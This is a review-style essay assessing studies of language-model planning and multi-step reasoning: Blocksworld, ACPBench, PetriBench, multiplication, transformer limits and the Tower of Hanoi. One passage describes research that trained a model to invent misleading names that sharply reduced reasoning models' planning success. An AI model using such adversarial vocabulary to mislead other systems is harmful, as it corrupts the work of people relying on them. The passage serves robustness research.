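The stronger evidence against prompting is that accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew, whichever prompt the model had. The examples in the prompts showed towers of 2 and 3 blocks, while the test problems had 3 to 20. On the kind of problem each prompt was written for, chain of thought stopped helping beyond a handful of blocks. The percentages in the table average over all heights, so the same model would have scored higher on a set with more short towers.

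Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned a procedure and were matching the problem to the pattern of the examples. The fall in accuracy alone can't establish this. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, because the hand has to pick up and stack every block except the bottom one. A model that understood the method perfectly but got each action wrong 2% of the time would complete 92% of three-block towers and only 46% of twenty-block towers. The paper's arithmetic experiments support the conclusion better, because models that made no errors on single operations still failed on long chains of them, though arithmetic may differ from stacking in this respect.

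Majority voting did not improve the prompts' scores much. Stechly and colleagues tested it in an appendix with five plans per problem, calling it self-consistency. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose from 24.5% to 26.4%. All other scores changed by less than three points.

On most problems the five plans were all different, so voting meant picking one at random, which is no better than asking once. Stechly and colleagues point to the number of possible plans, which is far larger than the number of answers to the multiple-choice questions on which voting had done well. But a table-to-stack problem has only one shortest plan, so if the model had usually been right, its plans would usually have matched. The right plan came up too rarely to win a vote. A plan checker would have had a better chance of finding it among the five.

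### More examples and a different format

Bohnet and Nova's group at Google DeepMind put far more solved examples in the prompt than the two or three used in earlier work. On problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 35% with one example to about 48% with 40, then stopped improving. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from almost zero to 43% with 200 examples. Even with very long prompts, both models left more than half of the problems unsolved.

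The way a problem was written also affected scores. On PlanBench's own three-block problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% when the prompt used English and 60% when it used PDDL, with one example in each case. On five-block problems the figures were 14% and 24%. The wording of the prompts also differed, so the notation may not explain the whole gap. Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier found that the models they tested did better in English. The low scores of 2024 were therefore partly due to format, and the best format depended on the model.

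Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than any of the prompts. Bohnet and colleagues generated about 25,500 training problems with three to seven blocks, solved them with a conventional planner, and fine-tuned a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on the solutions. On new problems of the same size, the original model scored 12.4% with 70 examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model scored 96.3%.

The trained model still did worse on larger problems, solving 81.6% of those with eight or nine blocks but 34.2% of a set with 8 to 20 blocks. A version trained on problems with 8 to 20 blocks solved only 67% of problems in that range.

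### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary PlanBench problems with no examples in the prompt. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems, on which earlier models had scored close to zero, and 37.3% of a new version in which the names were random strings. Adding a solved example to the prompt again lowered the score, to 41.6% on the Mystery problems.

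The old weakness reappeared on larger problems. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks that each needed at least 20 actions, and most of those it solved had plans shorter than 28 actions. It identified only 27% of 100 problems altered to have no solution as unsolvable, and produced full, necessarily invalid plans for 54%. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner solved every problem in the 600-problem sets in a fraction of a second each.

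In late 2024 it was still reasonable to doubt that language models could handle large planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report much stronger results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose current version includes models from 2026. They created 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes to target squares), Miconic (running a lift) and Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles). Some Blocksworld problems have as many as 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 actions.

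Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. Its prompt contained the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but no method for solving the problem. The conventional planners were LAMA, a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won two tracks of the 2023 competition. They had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names.

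| Solver | Solved out of 360, ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, which is too small a lead to count as a win. The gaps within single domains can be larger, as the model solved 21 more problems about preparing sandwiches and 15 fewer about rovers. On at least 79 problems, one succeeded and the other failed, so the overall difference is uncertain by at least 17 problems in either direction. Rough parity is still a large improvement on GPT-4.1, which solved 20 problems. But the models need large clusters of specialised chips, while the planners run on one processor core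 and often finish within seconds.

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, compared with 53 fewer for GPT-5. Gemini's smaller drop doesn't seem to be explained by it recognising the puzzles. In its reasoning, it identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but it solved 7 fewer problems both in those four and in the four it never identified.

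Tower height, the main weakness of the 2024 prompts, still limits newer models, though on much larger problems. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example and a harder version of the stacking task. Each block needed for the final tower started inside a separate tower of five to eight blocks, so the model had to uncover it first. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on problems whose final tower needed more than 100 blocks.

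When the same problems were worded as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks, the model began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. The paper says that successful plans were almost exactly as short as possible, but it also reports that the model found a shortest plan for only 21% of the ordinary problems and a valid plan for about 58%. The evidence that the model can build very tall towers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so efficiently.

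### Why training succeeded where prompts had not

The fine-tuning result is weak evidence that the model already had the ability and that prompts failed to bring it out. Training on 25,500 solved problems is enough to teach a model a new skill, so high scores afterward don't show that the skill was hidden in the original weights. Success after training on a handful of examples would have been better evidence. The trained model also had trouble with larger problems, which suggests that what it learned was tied to the sizes it had seen.

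The comparison between generations is harder to interpret. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably improved on GPT-4.1 because of its training on reasoning problems, but the two models also differ in other ways. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement GPT-4.1 could have reached with the right prompt.

In its written reasoning for Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. The universal algorithm prompt had explained the same method to GPT-4, which still failed on tall towers, so lacking the method can't be the only reason it failed. The newer models are probably much better at carrying the method out, which requires keeping an accurate record of where each block is over hundreds of actions.

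In the earlier example, a model with a 2% error rate per action completed 46% of twenty-block towers. To complete 95% of them, it could make only about one mistake per 740 actions. A prompt can supply a method in a few hundred words, but it is hard to see what wording would make a model that reliable. Reinforcement learning can reward reliability directly, because a program can check every plan.

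Training can also create new room for prompts to help. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would mislead reasoning models. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 89% with the ordinary names to 56% with random English words and 33% with the misleading names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44% and 40%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 did worse in a ReAct loop, scoring 64% with the ordinary names and 16% with the misleading ones.

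Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each name meant from its role in the rules, and rewrote the problems using its guesses. On a simple navigation task, it recovered most of the meanings and then solved the rewritten problems at a high rate. Results on Blocksworld were similar, though its guesses were somewhat less accurate. GPT-4 scored far lower with a translation, at 10%, but the tests differed. GPT-4 had to apply a key while planning, whereas DeepSeek-R1 received problems already rewritten in familiar words.

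## Planning: checking single steps and enumerating states

A score on full plans doesn't show which part of planning a model gets wrong. The model may mispredict what a single action does, or it may predict every action's effect correctly but fail to identify which situations can be reached from a given start. The second task is called state enumeration, and the number of situations grows quickly with the number of objects. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, while ten have almost 59 million.

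Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, test the parts of planning separately. Their benchmark has 1,040 questions, with ten of each type in each of 13 planning domains. The eight types are:

| Question type | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible in the current state |
| Progression | Every fact that a given action makes true or false |
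| Validation | The position of the first impossible action in a plan |
| Justification | A shorter plan, with one or two unnecessary actions removed |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true, or "None" |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible, or "None" |
| Landmarks | A fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan |

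A program checks the answers, and the scoring is strict. A model that lists five of six possible actions gets nothing.

Reasoning models already did better than others on some of the enumeration questions. o1-preview answered 66% of the reachability questions and 56% of the landmark questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 32% and 29%. On action reachability, o1-preview scored 12% and GPT-4o scored 1%, but 9 of o1-preview's 16 correct answers were "None". Kokel and colleagues allowed most models only 1,000 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model. That may be why DeepSeek-R1 scored 24% on reachability, below the 32% of DeepSeek V3, which has no built-in reasoning.

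### One planning ability or two

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions to test whether planning is a single ability. It tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, under three conditions. In the direct condition, built-in reasoning was off and the examples in the prompt showed only answers. In the chain-of-thought condition, reasoning was on and the examples included worked steps. In the scratchpad condition, the model ran in an agent program and kept files listing states left to explore, visited states, dead ends and candidate answers.

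They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty and 88% if ability is two units higher. Each combination of a model and a condition counted as a separate test-taker.

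With two abilities, the formula can combine them in different ways. The version that fitted best multiplies two chances of success:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a model is three units above a question's difficulty on the first ability and two units below it on the second. Multiplying the two factors, 95% and 12%, gives the model an 11% chance of answering correctly. Improving the first ability alone cannot raise that chance above 12%. Adding the two margins instead would put the model one unit above the difficulty overall and give it a 73% chance.

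The product formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both a single ability and two abilities that add up. A third and fourth ability improved this by at most 0.2 points. The gain from the second ability is small, but it is better evidence than the information criteria that Huang and colleagues also cite. One of these, the BIC, favours two abilities by about 52 points. The BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows, and the published values imply a sample size of nine, the number of models in that analysis. With the 27 combinations of model and condition as the sample size, the BIC would favour a single ability by more than 1,100 points.

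Applicability, validation and progression were hard mainly because they require judging single steps, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning. Reachability, landmarks and action reachability were hard mainly because they require what the same researchers call structural enumeration.

The second label is less well supported. Applicability questions were harder on the enumeration scale than reachability or landmark questions, perhaps because they ask for a complete list. Questions with longer plans were also somewhat easier on that scale, which is odd if the scale measures how hard it is to explore many states.

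### Model size, chain of thought and the scratchpad

The estimated ability to judge single steps rose steeply with model size, while the ability to enumerate states stayed flat. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size was associated with a gain of 4.34 in judging steps and 0.07 in enumerating states. Compared with direct answers, chain of thought was associated with a gain of 1.81 in judging steps, enough to turn a 50% chance into 86%, and a loss of 0.39 in enumerating states, which would turn 50% into 40%. The scratchpad was associated with a gain of 1.97 in judging steps and a loss of 1.19 in enumerating states. Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates.

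Larger models answered more of the enumeration questions correctly, even though the second ability stayed flat across model sizes. With chain of thought, the models averaged 28.5% on reachability and 29.3% on landmarks, while Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest, scored 56.9% and 53.8%. The product formula requires both abilities for every question, so the analysis can attribute this improvement to the first ability alone, and that may be correct.

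The scratchpad did not beat chain of thought on seven of the eight models for which Huang and colleagues had a working setup, although it should have helped with enumeration in particular, since it lets a model record which states it has visited. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with direct answers, 53.6% with the scratchpad and 62.0% with chain of thought. In an earlier run, a stronger scaffold with search tools and a memory that lasted through the session scored 56.3%, against 63.0% for chain of thought.

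Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy with the scratchpad was only 1% on the quarter of questions ranked hardest on the enumeration scale. This is weak evidence of a barrier, because the difficulty estimates come from how often the models failed, and the hardest quarter would therefore score low under almost any explanation.

In one transcript of a delivery problem, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, and instead named a flight that the plane could have made immediately. It applied the rule that planes fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from the plane's location instead of using the list in the problem. It wrote a note to check whether other locations might be airports and never did.

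### Supplying the enumeration

To find out which part of the work was failing, Huang and colleagues did some of it for the model. Answering an enumeration question takes three stages: representing the problem, exploring the states and reading off the answer. In one experiment, the model wrote a Python program that did the exploring. In another, called oracle injection, a conventional planning engine did the exploring and its results went into the prompt. The prompt never stated the answer itself. A further experiment used a memory loop, in which the model analysed its earlier failures and tried again. The percentages correct for Qwen3.5-27B were:

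| Question type | Chain of thought | Model's own program | Full enumeration supplied | Memory loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 | 65.4 |
| Action reachability | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| Progression | 76.2 | 13.1 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Validation | 93.1 | 55.4 | 94.6 | 96.2 |

The rise from 56.9% to 70.0% on reachability is 17 more correct answers out of 130. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the margin of error is about 12 points, only slightly smaller than the 13-point gain. Gemma 4 12B gained about 15 points from the same information, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

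Two controls show that the content of the added text mattered. Irrelevant filler of the same length left accuracy unchanged, while a distractor, an enumeration altered to support a wrong answer, lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.8 points. In the experiment with partial enumerations, accuracy fell from 55.4% with no enumeration to 36.9% with a list that covered roughly half of what was reachable. The model probably treated any fact missing from the list as unreachable.

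These controls show that the model relies on the list. They are weaker evidence that failing to enumerate states was the main reason for its earlier mistakes, because the full enumeration removed less than a third of them. With every reachable fact in the prompt, the model only had to name a fact that wasn't there, but it still got 39 of 130 questions wrong. Some of those errors may have occurred because the experimenters replaced very long lists with summaries.

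The enumeration made no difference for landmarks. A fact can be reachable without being necessary, so a list of reachable facts may not contain the information needed to answer the question.

The model's own programs did badly because most of them described the problem incorrectly. They enumerated the states correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and all 325 final answers were right. A model that is better at coding could therefore overcome this weakness with the same method. The token budget also limited Gemma 4 12B, which used its whole allowance of 32,768 tokens on reasoning in about half of its attempts.

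The memory loop's results conflict with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the second ability changes only with where the enumeration takes place. The loop supplied no enumeration, yet it raised Qwen's score by about 12 points on landmarks and 6 on reachability. It raised the second ability by an estimated 0.45 to 0.71, within the range of 0.22 to 0.80 for the full enumeration. How much of this gain counts as elicitation depends on the source of the feedback. If the model learned from the scoring program that an answer had failed, part of the gain came from oracle feedback.

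Scores on action reachability stayed very low throughout, with between 9 and 13 correct answers out of 130. Kokel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to actions usually having several preconditions, which must all hold in the same reachable state. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B scored only 10% when it was given the set of reachable actions. Perhaps the lists were too long to use, or the model had trouble constructing an action that was not on them.

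Models did much better when they only had to judge or choose answers than when they had to write them. With chain of thought, average accuracy on action reachability was 2.8% for written answers, 63.0% for yes-or-no questions and 69.0% for multiple choice with four options. Guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on multiple choice, so the yes-or-no result is only about 13 points above chance. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about large real-world networks, two of the three models answered "no" to at least 84 of 100 yes-or-no reachability questions.

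### Knowledge in the hidden states

A model might represent the right answer internally but fail to write it. Huang and colleagues looked for this with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probes correctly predicted whether a candidate answer was valid 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the model's own judgement.

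The model's hidden states therefore contain some information about validity that its judgements don't reflect. The probes found less information on most enumeration questions, with accuracy of 88% on progression, 71% on reachability and about 58% on landmarks and action reachability. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models largely lack the ability to enumerate, in which case better prompts would have little ability to elicit.

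In 32% of all samples, the probe was right and the model was wrong, which Huang and colleagues classify as a failure to express knowledge. In another 18%, both were wrong, and they classify the knowledge as absent. The 32% is about what we would expect if the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's. If a model is wrong half the time and a probe is right 66% of the time whether or not the model is, the probe will be right and the model wrong in 33% of samples. The classification therefore can't show that the model knew the answer to any particular question.

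The injection experiment gives another reason for doubt. Supplying the enumeration should have helped most where the model lacked the knowledge. It rescued 14.3% of those items and 12.2% of the items where the model supposedly had the knowledge but failed to express it, a difference well within chance.

The probes also had an advantage over the model because they were trained on labelled answers. A probe can learn to combine pieces of information that the model never combines, so a high score doesn't prove that a prompt could extract the same knowledge. A low score isn't conclusive either, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

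### Would better elicitation close the gap?

Huang and colleagues conclude that elicitation alone is unlikely to close the gap in enumeration. Their evidence partly supports this for the smaller open-weight models they tested, if elicitation means chain of thought and a scratchpad of files. The memory loop is an exception, and a scaffold that called a working state-exploration program could supply much of what the models lacked on reachability. The study's main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that it includes no frontier proprietary models. Such models now solve about as many full planning problems as the best conventional planners.

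*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests state enumeration on frontier models using Petri nets, which are diagrams of places that hold tokens (counters, not units of text) and transitions that move them. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens. It then removes those tokens and adds others elsewhere. In one task, the model must count the different arrangements of tokens that a given net can reach within a fixed number of firings. To do this, it has to follow every branch and avoid counting the same arrangement twice.

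On the 400 hardest questions of this type, the percentages correct at different reasoning settings were:

| Model | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 57.8 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 72.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.5 | 3.5 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol's weights were the same in all three runs. Changing only the amount of reasoning revealed an elicitation gap of at least 73 points on these questions, measured from the medium setting. More reasoning clearly improved this model's enumeration, but Grok 4.6 gained little, and Claude Opus 5 did worse at the highest setting than at the one below it. Gemma 4 31B stayed at the floor, as expected from the results for smaller models in Huang's study.

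Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to reason step by step did not make up for switching off its built-in reasoning. On a sample covering all the benchmark's tasks, it scored 54.3% with the instruction and 56.1% without it at the medium reasoning setting, a difference within chance. With reasoning switched off, it scored 25.7% with the instruction and 24.2% without it, about what guessing would give. It still wrote long derivations, sometimes as long as its usual reasoning, but in them it often stated counts it had never worked out.

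These results don't directly overturn Huang's, because counting arrangements within a fixed number of steps is a different task from finding a fact that can never become true. Another PetriBench task, which is closer to Huang's, is to decide whether a net can reach a deadlock (a state in which no transition can fire), with no limit on the number of steps. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.5% at medium effort, about the level of guessing, and 92.0% at extra high.

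In a sample of 2,960 wrong answers, Koussios and colleagues also found that mistakes about single transitions remained about as common at higher reasoning settings, while mistakes in searching and counting became rarer. Huang's split would suggest a different pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because an AI model classified the errors and the sample included at most three failures from each combination of model, task and difficulty.

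Training may explain why some models can use extra reasoning to enumerate states and others can't. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky compared chain of thought with reinforcement learning on full plans. With chain of thought, more plans could be executed, but only slightly more reached the goal. Reinforcement learning improved both measures, especially on longer problems.

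## Compositional reasoning: many simple steps combined

Small error rates ruin long plans, as with the twenty-block towers. The same arithmetic applies to any compositional task, where the answer comes from many simple operations and later operations use the results of earlier ones.

Multi-digit multiplication is the standard example. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, a person multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. They then multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the carried 6 to get 34, and write 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Every operation is easy, but one wrong carry makes the answer wrong. The number of operations also grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 one-digit products, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64, plus the carrying and adding.

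### A constant error rate

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error spoils the answer. The model then succeeds with probability p^n. To find the length of task that it completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
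|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

If errors at each step become ten times rarer, a model can handle chains of steps ten times as long. A prompt that changes neither the error rate per step nor the number of steps has no effect on the score.

A prompt that reduces errors or supplies a missing method can raise scores on shorter tasks but leave scores on very long ones near zero. If the gain shrinks as tasks get longer, as with the taller Blocksworld towers, that doesn't by itself show that the model failed to learn the method.

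### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested early-2023 models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. With no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. If each of the nine one-digit products counts as a step, GPT-4's score corresponds to about 94% accuracy per step.

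On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Adding solved examples that showed only the answer made little difference. Examples that showed every step raised scores, but this gain shrank to nothing as the problems grew.

Fine-tuning didn't remove the limit either. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, and training on written working had the same result. They then continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, spending $50,000 on plain answers and $40,000 on written working, but results on larger problems didn't improve. At least for GPT-3, this is better evidence of a missing capability than a failed prompt would be, because the experimenters changed the model's weights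 and still found no general skill.

Their explanation is that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they saw in training instead of applying the rules of multiplication. The calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers, which supports this explanation. But calculations that recur often may also be easier, so the correlation is only suggestive.

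They also checked every intermediate value in the models' written working. Errors inherited from an earlier step usually outnumbered errors in the step itself, and they take this as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. But any long calculation would show this pattern, because one early slip makes all the later values wrong even if the later operations are correct. More surprisingly, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, came with at least one error in the working, so the written steps can't have been the only source of those answers.

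*Faith and Fate* also has a mathematical argument, which extends the constant-error model by allowing for lucky recoveries. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, c an upper limit on the chance that a wrong value becomes right again at the next step, and s(n) the chance of being right after n steps. Then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1)).

If c is zero, this gives (1 − ε)^n, the constant-error model. Otherwise, the upper bound on the success rate falls towards c/(c + ε) as the task gets longer. With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, a very long task succeeds at most about 9% of the time.

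The result is correct but isn't specific to transformers, because it holds for anything with a steady error rate, including a person working by hand. It also doesn't establish how large ε is. Chain of thought would get around the limit only if writing the steps down made errors rarer or helped the model catch them afterwards. If a model with a 1% error rate per step noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate would be 0.1%, and the number of steps it could complete correctly half the time would rise from 69 to 693.

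### What the composition theorems prove

Other theoretical work examines what a transformer can compute even if it makes no random errors. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. For example, a user might list each person's mother and each mother's profession in a prompt, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

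They prove that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably if the lists are long enough. A layer has several attention heads, each of which combines information from all the tokens by taking a weighted average. With H heads, d numbers in each head's output, b bits of precision per number and n people on each list, the layer must sometimes fail when

H(d + 1)b < n log₂ n.

The proof models the layer as a conversation in which Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other, so Faye doesn't know whose profession matters and has to describe her whole list. With n people and n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists, so a full description takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one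 she has. But the layer's weighted average can carry only a short message from her, because for each head her tokens contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits of precision, the message has 66,048 bits, and the limit applies to lists of more than about 5,300 people. Failure isn't certain beyond that point, but with 10,000 people, the proof guarantees an error rate of at least 17% on randomly chosen lists.

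Real models have dozens of layers, and once the first layer has found someone's mother, a second can look up her profession. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to deeper networks. They showed that a transformer with any fixed number of layers L can compose L functions only if its width grows as a power of the input's length. Adding one more layer makes the task exponentially easier. Unlike earlier limits for multi-layer transformers, their proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture.

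Chain of thought avoids the bound for a single composition, because once the model has written that John's mother is Helen, it only has to look up Helen. For a long chain of lookups, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdb)) written steps. The proof uses chains whose length is proportional to the same square root, so a model that writes one line per lookup already meets the requirement. With the constants in the proof and the layer from the example, the theorem applies only to lists with more than 650 million entries. Chen and colleagues prove that chain of thought makes at least one task exponentially easier.

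Peng and colleagues also argue that multi-layer transformers can't solve some larger families of problems, if a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory is true. One is evaluating an arbitrary circuit of arithmetic operations, which they offer as an explanation for the multiplication failures of 2023. This explanation is doubtful, because Dziri and colleagues note that all three of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. Evaluating arbitrary circuits can be hard even if evaluating the particular circuit for multiplication isn't. The result also applies only when a model answers at once, and not when it writes out enough steps first.

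These theorems give a reason to expect models to fail when they answer a long compositional question directly, but they don't explain why models still fail after writing every step.

### Perfect single operations, wrong long answers

Stechly and colleagues looked for the source of those failures with tasks that can be made as long as needed. Besides their Blocksworld problems, they gave GPT-4 Turbo three simpler ones:

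- In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, a series of people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. The main set has 1 to 28 people.
- In the last-letter task, the model joins together the last letters of 1 to 20 words.
- In the arithmetic task, it simplifies a nested expression such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)) with 1 to 29 operations. Every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9.

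The percentages correct, averaged over all lengths, were:

| Prompt | Coin flip | Last letters | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 56.4 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 45.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7 | 52.5 | 56.1 | 42.8 |
| Examples with worked steps | 98.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 69.3 |
| Examples with incorrect steps | 96.8 | 48.2 | not tested | not tested |

The hint told the model that every intermediate answer has a single digit.

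Chain of thought added about 40 points on the first two tasks, among the largest gains from a prompt in this literature. The examples worked almost as well when they were incorrect, so their main effect was probably to get the model to write out steps.

The gains faded at very different rates as problems got longer. On coin flips, the model made no mistakes with up to four people and stayed above 90% until there were 31. On last letters and arithmetic, accuracy fell to the plain prompt's level within the range tested. The long last-letter answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the style of the output without teaching the model a procedure, but a model that follows the procedure and occasionally drops or repeats a letter would produce similar answers.

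To test directly whether errors accumulate, the researchers listed all 118 sums, differences, products and quotients of two one-digit numbers that give a one-digit result. Five models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered every one correctly at several temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks tokens). GPT-4 Turbo with chain of thought still failed on long expressions made up only of these operations.

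If every step were equally likely to go wrong, an error rate of about 5% per step would produce the average of 50.4% on arithmetic. But a model that made random errors at that rate on isolated operations would get all 118 right only about once in 400 tries, so mistakes in one-digit arithmetic are not the main cause of the failures.

Stechly and colleagues infer that the model must have failed to learn the algorithm, and that accumulated error isn't the problem. That doesn't follow, because each step in a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression accurately. A test of isolated operations can't detect errors in either of these tasks.

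*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes an error that such a test would miss. A very small model scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. In its working, it wrote correct one-digit products with the right number of zeros, but it usually failed on the last line, where it had to add as many as nine numbers at once.

The assumption that p stays constant also looks wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models received the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because earlier mistakes in the text made new ones more likely. The chance of completing a long task is therefore even lower than p^n.

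The hint shows that wording can affect accuracy per step. With worked examples, it raised the arithmetic average from 50.4% to 69.3%. Under the constant-error model, this means the error rate per step fell from about 5% to 2.6%. Perhaps the model could recognise a two-digit result as a mistake. But the hint lowered the score by 13 points when the prompt only said to think step by step, so it didn't reliably improve accuracy.

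### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The models in those experiments had no built-in reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a public argument about what the results meant. They tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking enabled) on four puzzles, usually collecting 25 answers per puzzle size and using a simulator to check every move. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens.

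In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves for N disks, or 255 for eight. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld.

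Every model's accuracy eventually dropped to about zero on every puzzle. Accuracy collapsed at about three pairs in River Crossing, which takes 11 moves, and four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping, which takes 24. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Near the collapse, models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

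The most direct test of prompting was to include pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models then had only to carry out the procedure, but their accuracy still collapsed at about the same point as before. The same happened on Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are limited in following logical steps as well as in finding solutions.

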